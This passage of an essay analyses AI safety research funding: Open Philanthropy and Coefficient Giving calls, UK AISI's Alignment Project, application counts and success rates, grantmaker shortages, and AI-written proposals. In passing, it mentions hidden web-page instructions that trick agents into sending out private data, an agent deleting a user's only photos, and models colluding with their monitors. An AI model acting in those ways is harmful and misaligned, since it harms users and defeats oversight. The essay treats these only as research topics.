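Huan Sun, a computer scientist at Ohio State, won two grants from Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. TDAI (2025) announced them in September as the university's first under that call. One project is about agents that use a computer on someone's behalf, and the other about weaknesses in how language models reason. Granted AI, a grant-search site, reposted the College of Engineering's fuller description.

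Sun was already working on the safety of such agents. In June, TDAI's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) had announced her Schmidt Sciences award for defending them against attackers. The headline wrongly said she was leading the whole $10 million program, when she had won one of its first 27 grants. Schmidt Sciences' *Huan Sun* describes her earlier research on attacks against language models and web agents as a strong foundation for the new work.

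The computer-use project for Open Philanthropy involves no attacker. In her earlier field, a typical danger was a web page with a hidden instruction that tricks an agent into sending out private data. In the new project, someone might ask an agent to free up disk space, and the agent might delete the only copy of their photographs. Preventing such mistakes is closer to alignment in the strict sense than defending against attackers is.

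Sun can probably reuse software and knowledge from her earlier work, which makes the move easier but doesn't mean she has only renamed that work. The sceptics would have a stronger case if her group was already running tests without attackers before the call opened in February 2025. If those tests began afterwards, and her security research continued at the same pace, the grant probably led to additional research.

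The project on reasoning is harder to classify. It covers the "reversal curse", in which a model that has read "the founder of Norvik is Anna Berg" may be able to name the founder of Norvik but not the company Anna Berg founded. It also covers failures in multi-hop reasoning, which requires a model to combine several facts. Anyone building a better chatbot would want to fix these problems, but they also matter for safety, because an evaluator who asks about something dangerous in only one direction might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't know it.

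Sun hopes the research will lead to better safeguards. A safeguard that helped even among equally capable models would be good evidence, by Ren and colleagues' standard, that the project had produced safety research, but it wouldn't show that the call had changed her plans. To judge that, it would help to know whether her group had published on the reversal curse before the call, and whether those papers mentioned safety. A continuous series of similar papers would point to relabeling, though the grant might still have paid for experiments she couldn't otherwise afford.

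### The case for funding work already under way

A grant can speed up an existing project. Suppose one student would have spent four years on the overconfidence study in the imaginary laboratory. A grant pays for a second student, and together they finish in two. The total work is the same, but the results arrive two years earlier, which could matter a lot if the models they studied would otherwise be out of date. The call has added something, even though an outsider comparing the proposal with the laboratory's earlier plans would see no difference.

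This only works if a lack of money was slowing the project. If the university would have paid for the second student anyway, the grant doesn't speed it up. Adding people doesn't always make research faster, either.

Some people who design funding programs think those programs should give more attention to what applicants are already doing. Heinze (2008) argued that programs for ground-breaking research should take an applicant's ongoing work into account. The organizers of the *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge*, a short research competition, saw high value in "re-expressing" established ideas from physics for AI safety. On this view, Silverstein's existing optimizer is a reason to fund her, as long as the funding is for trying it on an alignment problem.

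Researchers who adopt a label to get funding may also have to do some of what it promises later, as happened in nanotechnology. According to Rip and Voß, the nanotechnology boom at first let scientists carry on with their own interests, but by the late 2000s politicians wanted practical results from the funding. The main Dutch research consortium, NanoNed, had described its work as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor had to tie much of its research to energy, water, health and food, and faced political pressure to spend 15 percent of its budget on the possible risks of nanotechnology.

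Work at Ohio State may be an early sign of this. By March 2026, its researchers had received more than $800,000 from Coefficient Giving, and their topics had grown to include language models that collude with the systems monitoring them, a subject with little use outside AI safety. But the Dutch government could make demands because scientists needed it to renew their funding. A funder that pays for a single project of a year or two has much less influence over what its winners do next, unless they hope to win again.

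## The view that people, more than grant money, are the limit

Many grantmakers now think that alignment research has enough money but too few people who can found an organization, lead a project, train newcomers or tell a good proposal from a bad one. A new call does little to produce such people, and it adds to the work of the few who review proposals.

### Coefficient Giving's money and staff

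Much of the evidence comes from Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder in the field. Its technical AI safety team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and over $140 million in 2025. Mendel wrote that the team had only three grant investigators in late 2025, which works out to nearly $50 million per investigator that year. These sums exclude grants for AI governance and for training people, according to a job notice from Open Philanthropy (2025).

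Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives larger figures for a wider category that also includes security and field-building (bringing people into the field and supporting them there).

| What the figure covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants by the technical AI safety team | $40M | Over $140M | — |
| Commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168M | $351M | On track for over $1B |

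In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in the wider category, almost nine times what it had planned to spend on its 2025 technical call. It still named staff time as its main constraint.

Larger grants partly explain how Coefficient Giving's spending can grow sixfold in two years despite the staff bottleneck it complains of. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, is to get more than $70 million over two years. The same money would pay for 140 university projects at $500,000 each, but someone would have to investigate all 140. Coefficient Giving has also simplified its approval process, so that a typical grant needs only one person's agreement besides the investigator's. When staff are scarcer than money, large grants to familiar groups are the easiest way to spend more, because small academic grants take more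 staff time per dollar.

### From reading applications to recruiting founders

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026), a managing director at Coefficient Giving, explained how the organization was changing its approach. Its AI teams fund proposals that people send in and renew grants to groups that have done well. They also do active grantmaking, which includes recruiting founders and helping them get started. His colleagues were spending more time on active grantmaking because "many critical gaps remain that we haven't gotten good applications for."

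Muehlhauser's examples included a credible scorecard of AI companies, more specialized outside auditors, and better ways to monitor the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer. Only the last is alignment research in the strict sense.

Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar, and Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient Giving had to close its AI governance call to make room for it. That call covered subjects such as law, policy and international agreements, and was separate from the 2025 technical call. Coefficient Giving had hoped to keep it open indefinitely, and suggested that applicants spend no more than an hour on the first form. It closed the call on 25 January 2026, saying it wanted more of its staff to look for gaps and fill them.

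Julian Hazell, who worked on the governance team until early 2026, recalled in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund get rejected, or wait too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Short expressions of interest save applicants time, but the funder still has to investigate every promising one.

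The shortage of people may be harder to fix in governance than in alignment research, though, because a new auditing organization needs a founder, while an economist can answer one of UK AISI's questions without starting an organization.

Coefficient Giving still issues open invitations. Its *Project Tailwind* (2026), launched in September, calls for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives on problems that "no one owns". Coefficient Giving thinks many people now at leading AI companies could do more good by starting something of their own.

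### Resolution

Coefficient Giving made its largest-ever AI safety grant to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving. Irving was chief scientist at AISI, and two other founders came from the AISI team that ran the Alignment Project. The other founders came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn.

According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. AISI's timetable allowed about two months between the EOI deadline and its decisions, though its program was worth far less in total.

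Resolution wants its researchers in one organization because it expects their subjects to depend on each other. For example, a complexity theorist might prove that honest argument is the winning strategy in a debate between AI systems. The proof would be of little use if a neural network never found that strategy during training, and predicting what a network will find is a question for learning theory. Resolution's founders argued in its launch post that separate groups might exchange such ideas only every six months, which is too slow if AI could far surpass people within a few years. A call that makes 60 awards to teams around the world doesn't solve that problem, even if every project is good.

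Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its founders wrote that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams was already making it hard to spend the available money, and that Resolution might make this worse by recruiting the same people. They don't currently plan to take on researchers who still need a lot of mentoring.

If Resolution hires someone who would have worked on alignment anyway, the grant may still make that person more productive by providing engineers, computing and better colleagues. AISI's alignment team lost people to Resolution. That may partly explain why AISI thinks another program like the Alignment Project is unlikely in 2026, but a tight budget would explain it equally well.

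### Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians

Jacob Tsimerman, a professor at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, in July 2026. He then took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Twelve days after first speaking with him, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for him to set up an institute.

The Mathematical AI Safety Institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with people who build advanced AI models (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). The institute aims to find precise ways to measure the risks of AI.

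This has the same aim as AISI's call but uses a different method. AISI published problems and waited for mathematicians to notice them. Tsimerman can phone people who know his work, and they will probably take the subject more seriously because he does. They will also spend months among people who know the field, which a newcomer with a grant at her home university usually can't.

The institute isn't yet a clear success for active grantmaking. Coefficient Giving hasn't said which side approached the other, and a mathematician may spend a semester in California and then go back to number theory. The institute's success, like that of a funding call that attracts newcomers, will depend on whether the newcomers stay in alignment research.

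### Could existing organizations take more money?

In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, the blogger Scott Alexander objected that a shortage of grantmakers needn't leave money unspent. He named five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million, including METR and Apollo, which test AI models, and MATS, which trains new researchers. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which brings in temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him. They investigate for a month or two and then move millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and that if it does harm, the fund should stop.

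Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups, but gave several reasons why a good one might still need money. It might want other funders to avoid depending too heavily on Coefficient Giving. It might have a useful way to spend another $10 million that was still worse than Coefficient Giving's other options. Or it might be waiting for an investigator to have time for it. He added that his new hires would probably spend most of their time on strategy and recruiting founders, which require much more knowledge of the field than judging applications does.

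Only the wait for an investigator comes from a shortage of grantmakers. An organization that wants to depend less on its main funder needs more money from other funders. A group falls below Coefficient Giving's threshold because of a judgment about what counts as good enough. Another commenter, Julia Wise, noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of Alexander's five groups, mostly within the past year. Their disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly successful groups should grow.

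Alexander's objection has weakened somewhat since May, because Coefficient Giving has been doing more of what he wanted. Besides its grant to Redwood, it renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years. That is more than double what it gave Epoch in the previous four years.

### How scarce are grantmakers?

Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants full-time, though he spent only 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter under Muehlhauser's post, assumed there were 50 grantmakers and about 1,400 people working on AI safety, or 28 people per grantmaker. That is about three organizations of ordinary size, and he thought one grantmaker should manage more.

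A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that it should be compared with the number of people who could work on AI safety if someone funded them. Abramovitch wasn't persuaded. He wrote that if there is plenty of money but a lack of good projects, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects themselves.

Aaron Scher went further and suggested that extra staff to read applications would achieve little, because he thought the field had lots of money and few strong applicants. He thought more grantmakers would help only if active grantmaking works, and he hadn't seen enough evidence to be confident that it does.

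This view seems right, but the public evidence for it is thin. Theorem is a good case, and 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes another. Coefficient Giving gave two researchers leaving a major AI laboratory the money to start an organization. Both had other offers, and the grantmaker Catherine Brewer thought a slower decision would probably have lost them. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Hazell wrote that many of the most impressive successes he knew of were too sensitive to describe, so outsiders have to take them on trust.

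Hazell also told the history of MATS, which suggests some caution about funding mainly established people. MATS began as a student side project, and its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Coefficient Giving supported it with $250,000 in 2019. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time. A funder too busy to look at small proposals from unknown applicants could easily miss a similar program.

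Coefficient Giving's own hiring shows how hard it is to judge a claim that people are scarce. Muehlhauser wrote that it had extended the deadline for its grantmaking jobs because too few people had applied. A rejected applicant later posted the email he received, which put the total number of applicants at over 1,500. Several commenters felt that the organization had wasted their time.

Both statements could be true if very few of the 1,500 were suitable. Muehlhauser said he kept the standard high partly because managers' time was also scarce, and Mendel recalled that when he got his own offer, no other candidate was left. But the shortage then depends on the standard, which Mendel acknowledged might be too high. Buhl, another commenter, asked why funders didn't investigate grants less thoroughly instead of hiring more people. Hazell answered that they had already begun doing so.

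### Plenty of beginners, few mentors

Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published writing on hiring, estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete technical research fellowships that year. Many of these programs accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Organizations still struggle to find senior researchers, and especially research managers.

MATS found the same in late 2025, when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Organizations with few experienced people can't supervise many beginners, so they hire only people who can already work alone, and beginners never get the experience they need. MATS thought AI was making this worse by raising the standard human researchers have to meet.

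The evidence for a shortage of founders is weaker. Zurek had heard of organizations that struggled to find a leader, but she found no solid data on a shortage. She also warned that her review relied heavily on a few sources, especially MATS and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. Funders who are recruiting have a reason to emphasize their need for recruits, and a training program has a reason to describe a shortage that training could fix.

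A shortage of mentors can also be an argument for funding calls aimed at universities. Professors supervise beginners as part of their job, and one who moves into alignment brings that skill, even if she has to learn the subject first.

### What money can still buy

Funders can respond to a shortage of experienced people by offering higher pay. *How to Actually Spend Billions on AI Safety* (2026), a post on the blog The Counterfactual, argued that research couldn't absorb billions of dollars because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. It recommended spending the first billions on media and political campaigns, which can already use such sums. But it also proposed hiring senior researchers away from AI companies, where it estimated that most of them earn $500,000 to $1 million a year. The Alignment Project's largest award, £1 million, would cover little more than a year for someone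 at the top of that range. A shortage of people is therefore partly a shortage of money, because calls with academic budgets can't match those salaries.

Funders can also buy computing instead of labor. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* argues that funders have spent far too little and too cautiously, and that paying for AI systems to do research would let them spend large sums quickly. Resolution plans to do much of this. Its founders expect most of their impact to come from automation, but they think AI systems still lack the best researchers' judgment about which theorem to prove or which experiment to run. People with that judgment might become even more valuable, because a few of them could direct a great deal of automated work.

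The grant money may not last. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. Much of the new philanthropy is expected to come from those companies' shares, and Chen suspected that existing funders such as Dustin Moskovitz were also heavily exposed to AI. After a crash, the field might have more trained people than it could fund.

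### Many applications, no suitable project

On this view, a call can draw many applications and still get none on the topics the funder cares about most. Suppose a funder lists 20 topics and receives 500 expressions of interest. Its top priority is a topic that requires someone who knows both complexity theory and how to train large models. Only a dozen such people exist, and none of them applies because they all like their current jobs. Doubling the budget would fund more projects on the other 19 topics. A grantmaker who spent two months persuading one of the dozen to change jobs might do more for the funder's main goal.

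Low success rates don't by themselves show that money is short. A funder with money to spare might reject most applicants because they are weak, or because nobody has time to assess them properly. Coefficient Giving also expects to keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets.

A call can add to the shortage of people by requiring so much of one applicant. *What's wrong with grantmaking* points out that an applicant usually has to identify a gap in the field, design a project to fill it, and be the right person to run it. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, separates these tasks by letting people submit a proposal without offering to lead the work. It pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes, then helps find a leader and a funder. UK AISI had already done some of the applicants' work by describing its research problems in detail. Either approach lets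 more people contribute an idea, but someone still has to be free to carry it out.

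## How many applied, and what the numbers show

Few funders have published how many applications they received, and not all of those counted the same thing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the fullest figures, for the Alignment Project, which received more than 800 expressions of interest. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports over 300 applications for its earlier Systemic Safety grants, and its *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* reports over 100 applications to that fund in three months. The Frontier Model Forum reported over 100 proposals for the 11 grants it announced from the AI Safety Fund.

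The Long-Term Future Fund is a useful comparison from outside the big calls. It is a standing charitable fund that makes small grants, many to individuals working on AI safety. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, who help run it, published its figures for May 2023 to March 2024.

| Program | Source | Applications | Left after first screening | Awards | Awards ÷ applications | Awards ÷ screened applications |
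|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | AI Security Institute | 800+ EOIs | 101, invited to write full proposals | 60 | 7.5% | 59% |
| Systemic Safety grants | UK AISI | 300+ | 82 | 20 | 6.7% | 24% |
| AI Safety Fund, 11-grant cohort | Frontier Model Forum | 100+ | — | 11 | 11% | — |
| Challenge Fund, first three months | UK AISI | 100+ | — | — | — | — |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Zhang and colleagues | 825 | 672 | 159 | 19.3% | 23.7% |

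Where a funder gave only a minimum number of applications, such as "800+", the true success rate is slightly lower than the one in the table.

AISI's two completed programs had similar overall success rates, but AISI rejected most Alignment Project applicants earlier in the process. It turned down about 87 percent of them based on a short expression of interest, then funded more than half of those who wrote a full proposal. For the Systemic Safety grants, more than 150 outside reviewers passed 82 applications to an expert panel. The panel assessed them, and AISI then funded a quarter.

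Screening also affects the other two rates. The Long-Term Future Fund turned down 153 applications without a full evaluation, and leaving them out raises its success rate by more than four percentage points. The Frontier Model Forum described its 100 or more proposals as "competitive", so it may have left out the weakest ones before counting. Its figure also combines several calls on different subjects, and their success rates may have varied a lot.

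There seems to be no public count of applications for several of the largest calls. Before the deadline for its Superalignment Fast Grants, OpenAI warned that it expected "a lot of applications", but that advice and the announcement came too early to include a final number. Schmidt Sciences named its first 27 projects without saying how many teams had applied, and it doesn't appear to have published a count for its 2026 call either. There also appears to be no published count for the NSF program or Open Philanthropy's 2025 call.

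Adding up the published counts wouldn't give the number of people interested in alignment. AISI invited unsuccessful applicants from its earlier programs to try the Alignment Project, so some of them are probably in the table twice. OpenAI let people join several applications, while NSF limited each investigator to one proposal per deadline.

### Too little money, or too few good proposals?

A funding call's success rate doesn't show how many more good projects a larger budget would support. Suppose two funders each receive 800 applications and make 60 awards, a success rate of 7.5 percent. The first thinks 200 of the proposals are good but can afford only 60. The second thinks only 60 are good and has money left over. Doubling the budget would pay for 60 more good projects at the first funder and none at the second.

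A funder may change its standard for grants when its budget changes. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers raised theirs at the end of 2022, when there was less money for this kind of work, and raised it again several times as the fund itself ran short of cash. The standard peaked around September 2023. Donations then recovered, helped by a two-to-one match from Open Philanthropy, and the managers lowered the standard to roughly its early 2023 level. Zhang expected projects that had narrowly failed at the peak to narrowly pass in 2024.

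Money was clearly a limit for that fund at that time. That may not be true of the large calls of 2025, because the fund's average grant was only about $38,000 and philanthropic spending on AI safety has grown enormously since then.

A funder's standard is also imprecise, because managers can disagree about whether an application meets it. One of the fund's grants, for $99,330, went to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which runs websites for people interested in AI safety. The main investigator strongly supported the grant, but two other managers who looked at it closely weren't convinced that it was good enough. The managers voted, and it passed. Different managers might have rejected the same application, and it could then have been counted as evidence that good proposals were scarce.

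The Alignment Project's budget changed too, from about £15 million to over £27 million. The AI Security Institute (AISI) now reports awarding that larger sum in the first round, or about £450,000 per project. At that average, £15 million would have paid for only about 33 projects, so AISI seems to have found about 27 more that it was willing to fund once it had the money. This is evidence against the idea that good proposals had run out.

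AISI may have lowered its standard as the budget grew, or given larger grants than it otherwise would have. Some of the money was computing credits, which can't pay a salary. But AISI had shortlisted 101 proposals, about three times as many as £15 million could cover. Unless it already knew more money was coming, it must have expected to turn down about two-thirds of the teams it had chosen to work with.

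### Measuring demand in money

A call is oversubscribed when demand exceeds what it can fund. Counting applications is a crude way to measure this, because an applicant to the Alignment Project could ask for £50,000 or £1 million. AISI hasn't published the total that applicants requested, but the average award gives a rough estimate:

800 applications × £450,000 = £360 million

Estimated demand was 13 times the £27 million that AISI awarded and 24 times what it had at the start. The estimate assumes that unsuccessful applicants wanted as much, on average, as successful ones received. If the average request was £200,000, demand would have been £160 million, or about six times the money awarded. If it was £700,000, demand would have been £560 million, or about 21 times.

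These sums are more than a richer funder could have spent well, because some applicants will have misunderstood the call and others will have proposed work that no alignment researcher would want. A more cautious estimate includes only the 41 teams that AISI shortlisted and then rejected. Funding them at £450,000 each would have cost another £18 million.

The £18 million of unfunded shortlisted work is probably a minimum, because the AI Security Institute planned to screen all 800 EOIs within a week. If two people spent 15 minutes each on every EOI, the reading would take 400 hours, or a full week's work for ten people. Reviewers working at that speed can easily reject an economist who has a good idea but explains poorly why it matters for alignment. The £360 million is therefore best seen as an estimate of interest.

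### Open Philanthropy's offer to spend more

In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy said it planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months, but could spend substantially more depending on the quality of the applications. This offer was more revealing than most, because funders usually stop when they reach a set budget, and nobody learns how much they would have spent on good proposals.

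Open Philanthropy meant the call partly as a test of demand, so the total amount awarded would have been the call's most useful result. A total of $80 million would have shown that at least $80 million worth of proposals met Open Philanthropy's standard, while $25 million would have suggested that it ran out of good proposals before it ran out of money.

Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published how much the call paid out in total. Its technical AI safety team's spending rose sharply that year, but the team also gives general support to organizations such as FAR.AI and Redwood Research and helps to start new ones, according to Open Philanthropy's job notice for new grantmakers. The team's spending could therefore have risen just as much whether the call paid out $30 million or $80 million.

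Even a published total would have been hard to interpret, because the team was short of grantmakers and was triaging promising proposals "aggressively". Spending below $40 million might have meant that good proposals were scarce, or that the team didn't have time to investigate them.

Open Philanthropy said that if it could hire more grantmakers, it might reopen the call, and perhaps keep it open permanently, to match the "substantial interest" from researchers throughout the year. This is one modest sign that the quality was high, because a funder disappointed by its applicants would have less reason to reopen the call, although it might do so in the hope of better applicants.

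### What competition costs

When success rates are low, applicants spend much of their time on proposals that aren't funded. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) cites a survey in which professors at top US universities spent 8 percent of their working time on grant proposals, which was 19 percent of the time they had for research. The paper uses the economic theory of contests to compare the amount of research lost to proposal writing with the amount a funding competition supports.

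In their model, each scientist has an idea for a project with scientific value *v*. The funder can't see *v*, only the strength *x* of her proposal, which she can raise by working on it longer. She gives up research worth *c*(*v*, *x*) to do so, but recovers a share *k* of that because writing sharpens her ideas. Better ideas are easier to turn into strong proposals, so proposals help the funder choose.

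Winning may also bring a private benefit, *v*₀, such as prestige or promotion, which adds nothing to science. If a proposal of strength *x* has a probability *η*(*x*) of winning, the scientist chooses the strength that maximizes

(*v*₀ + *v*)*η*(*x*) − (1 − *k*)*c*(*v*, *x*)

The first part is what she can expect to gain, and the second is the research she loses for good.

Suppose, for simplicity, that reviewers rank every proposal correctly and there is enough money for ten scientists. To keep the eleventh out, the ten must write proposals so demanding that she would gain nothing by matching them, and everyone ranked below her stays out too. The tenth scientist's idea is hardly better than the eleventh's, so the research she gives up to write her proposal is worth almost as much as the grant. The best scientist meets the same standard with less work because her idea is easier to defend.

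Gross and Bergstrom illustrate the model with numbers they chose, not estimates from data. Ideas range in value from 0.25 to 1, and good ones are rare. With these numbers and perfect reviewers, their formulas give the following averages per funded project. In the last column, winning also brings a private benefit of 0.25.

| Share of all potential applicants funded | Value of the project | Research lost to writing | Research lost if winning brings a private benefit |
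|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 7.5% | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

As money gets scarcer, the average funded project gets better, but the research lost to writing proposals grows faster. The net gain per project falls from 0.28 when the funder can support 45 percent of potential applicants to 0.13 when it can support 7.5 percent. If scientists also want the prestige of winning, a competition for scarce grants prevents more research than it funds. Gross and Bergstrom found the same decline in efficiency when they assumed that reviewers could spot weak proposals but struggled to choose among strong ones.

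These figures don't apply directly to the Alignment Project's 7.5 percent. In the model, the percentage funded is a share of everyone who might have applied, including people who don't apply because they have no chance. The model also describes long-running competitions, in which scientists have learned how strong a proposal needs to be. Nobody knew the odds when AISI opened its first round, and some people might not have applied if they had.

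Applicants from other fields may also gain more from writing a proposal than the illustrative *k* of one-third implies. An economist who spends a week working out whether her methods apply to AI systems learns something about alignment even if AISI rejects her proposal. She might apply again with a better idea, or send the proposal to another funder, which the model leaves out.

### What short applications change

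A short first stage limits the time that losing applicants spend. Suppose again that an EOI takes two days and a full proposal takes twenty. The Alignment Project's 800 EOIs and 101 full proposals would then have taken 3,620 working days, or about 60 per award. If all 800 applicants had written full proposals, the total would have been 16,000 days, or 267 per award. Fewer people would have applied if the call had required a full proposal from the start, but even 400 applicants would have spent 8,000 days.

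Making proposals easier to write wouldn't save time by itself, at least in Gross and Bergstrom's model. If a new tool halved the work needed to reach any given standard, applicants would use the time they saved to write stronger proposals, because they would still be competing for the same grants. The ease of writing cancels out in the formulas, so the amount of research lost stays the same. A 500-word limit is important because it makes it harder for applicants to keep outdoing each other.

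A short expression of interest gives reviewers less information than a full proposal. They may rely more on an applicant's reputation, which favors established researchers, or may choose almost at random among ideas that look equally good.

Some funders use partial lotteries, in which reviewers decide which proposals are good enough and the funder draws the winners from those. New Zealand's Health Research Council and the Volkswagen Foundation had both begun doing this by 2019. Since qualifying brings only a chance of a grant, applicants have less reason to polish their proposals. The table's first row shows the model's results for a funder that can support only 7.5 percent of potential applicants but lets 45 percent into the draw. Its projects are worth less on average, but the net gain is about twice as large.

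A German funding line went further and drew lots before peer review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (2025) reports a larger share of women and lower estimated costs. This is some empirical evidence for an idea that Gross and Bergstrom supported mainly with theory, though an alignment funder might reasonably worry that the draw would eliminate the one applicant who could work on its most important topic.

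### Proposals written with AI

AI tools now let people produce applications very quickly, which makes success rates harder to compare over time. In a policy notice, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2025) reported evidence that these tools had enabled individual investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. From September 2025, NIH limited each investigator to six applications per calendar year, with exceptions for training and conference grants. It also said it wouldn't treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicant's original ideas.

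Few investigators were near that limit, and NIH expected the cap to affect relatively few. The notice is therefore good evidence that one person can use AI to submit very many applications, but not that AI had greatly increased the total by then. NSF has limited its AI safety program to one proposal per investigator since early 2023, so a cap isn't necessarily a response to applicants' use of AI.

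Europe has seen a much larger increase. The European Research Council (ERC) received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants, 60 percent more than the year before. These grants support early-career researchers in every field. The ERC expected to fund about 5 percent of the applications, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). In the previous round, it funded 8.8 percent.

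AI may have contributed to the increase, but the ERC had also changed its eligibility rules. Researchers could previously apply between two and seven years after finishing a PhD, and can now apply at any time in the first ten, according to Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026). That doubles the window from five years to ten, which could explain the whole increase.

But the new rule can't explain the growth in the ERC's other programs. Applications for its Advanced Grants, which are for established researchers, rose by 37 percent between 2024 and 2026. Applications for Synergy Grants, which fund small groups, rose by 34 percent in 2026 after a 30 percent rise the year before. Better AI tools could explain this growth, but so could tighter research budgets elsewhere. More US-based researchers have been applying too, though they account for little of the growth.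 They submitted 169 applications for the 2026 Starting Grants, up from 116, while total applications rose by 879.

*LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) looked for AI's influence on proposals by searching 221,425 abstracts from NSF, NIH and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) for words and phrases that AI models overuse. The abstracts all came from successful applications, so they can't show how many extra proposals AI has produced.

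*The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) is more informative because its data include rejected proposals. It covers confidential NSF and NIH submissions from two large American universities, for projects due to start between 2023 and 2025. At NIH, proposals with high AI involvement were about four percentage points more likely to win funding than those with low involvement, after adjusting for the amount requested and for differences between investigators, fields and years. At NSF, AI involvement was not significantly related to winning funding.

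Dismissing AI-assisted proposals as junk would therefore be wrong. The NIH result might mean that AI helps scientists explain good ideas, or that it makes ordinary ideas look better than they are. The second would be a serious problem for funders. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, reviewers can judge an idea by the strength of its proposal only because poor ideas are harder to write up well. If AI can write an excellent proposal for almost any idea, funders will need other evidence, such as an interview or a small pilot project.

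Some funders may respond by using AI to screen applications. CRANE, which ran a UKRI-funded British cybersecurity call, used AI to reject half of the applications before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash, CRANE agreed to reassess them all, as Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported in October.

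None of the main alignment funders seems to have published an estimate of how many of its applications were written with AI help. A form like the Alignment Project's, with about 1,200 words, would be easy to draft with a chatbot. But AISI's applications came from 466 institutions, so less than half were repeat submissions from the same institution, and a few people sending in dozens each can't explain most of the interest.

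AI could still have encouraged many people to send in one application each. Suppose 300 of the 800 applied only because a chatbot made it easy, and none of them won. Without them, the success rate would have been 12 percent instead of 7.5 percent, with the same number of good proposals and the same funding. If a future call has 2,000 applicants, that might mean that alignment has become much more popular, or only that writing 1,200 words now takes almost no effort.

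## Which research topics applicants chose

No major alignment funder seems to have published the topics of its rejected applications, so outsiders can only infer how many applicants chose the popular topics. The Alignment Project's 800 applicants, for example, might have proposed several hundred different ideas, or a few dozen ideas many times over.

Lists of awards are a poor guide to which topics applicants chose. Suppose half of 800 proposals are about interpretability, and a funder that wants variety funds ten of them and gives the other 50 awards to proposals on other topics. The awards would look diverse even though half the proposals were on one topic.

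The closest thing to a published breakdown is Open Philanthropy's list of awards from the 2021 call, grouped by research direction. The list has five recipients under interpretability and two under measuring and forecasting risks. Good Ventures later named 24 recipients in all. Unless some of the others also belong under interpretability, that subject had slightly less than an even share of the recipients across the call's four directions. Measuring and forecasting risks had a much smaller share, perhaps because few people applied to work on it or because few of their proposals were good.

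### What the field was already working on

Arb Research publishes an annual list, the *Shallow review of technical AI safety*, with funding from Coefficient Giving. The 2025 edition covers the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts about 800 papers, posts and other links into around 70 research agendas. The agendas fall into seven groups, not counting the items listed by company.

| Group | Examples | Outputs | Share |
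|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box methods | Training, filtering and controlling models without looking inside them | About 220 | 29% |
| White-box methods | Interpretability, lie detectors | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | Tests of what models can do and how they misbehave | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | Mathematical models of agents and their goals | 65 | 8% |
| Multi-agent approaches | Interacting AI systems, conflicting human values | 62 | 8% |
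| Using AI to oversee AI | Debate, weaker models supervising stronger ones | 25 | 3% |
| Safety by construction | Systems with built-in guarantees | 13 | 2% |

Five agendas account for about a quarter of all outputs. Red-teaming, or attacking models to see how they misbehave, has 57, and sparse coding, a kind of interpretability, has 44. Tests of what models can do have 34, reverse engineering of networks has 33, and AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely out of a model that may be working against its users, has 22. If outputs were spread evenly across agendas, any five would account for about 7 percent.

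The counts are rough because Arb spent about two hours on each entry and one paper can appear under several agendas. Arb also splits white-box research into 14 agendas, so each looks smaller than interpretability as a whole. More seriously, the review mostly covers "legible work on legible problems", meaning topics on which people can already write a paper. Someone who spends the year stuck on a hard problem adds nothing to the count, so the review probably overstates how many people work on topics that produce papers quickly.

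### Open Philanthropy's stars and daggers

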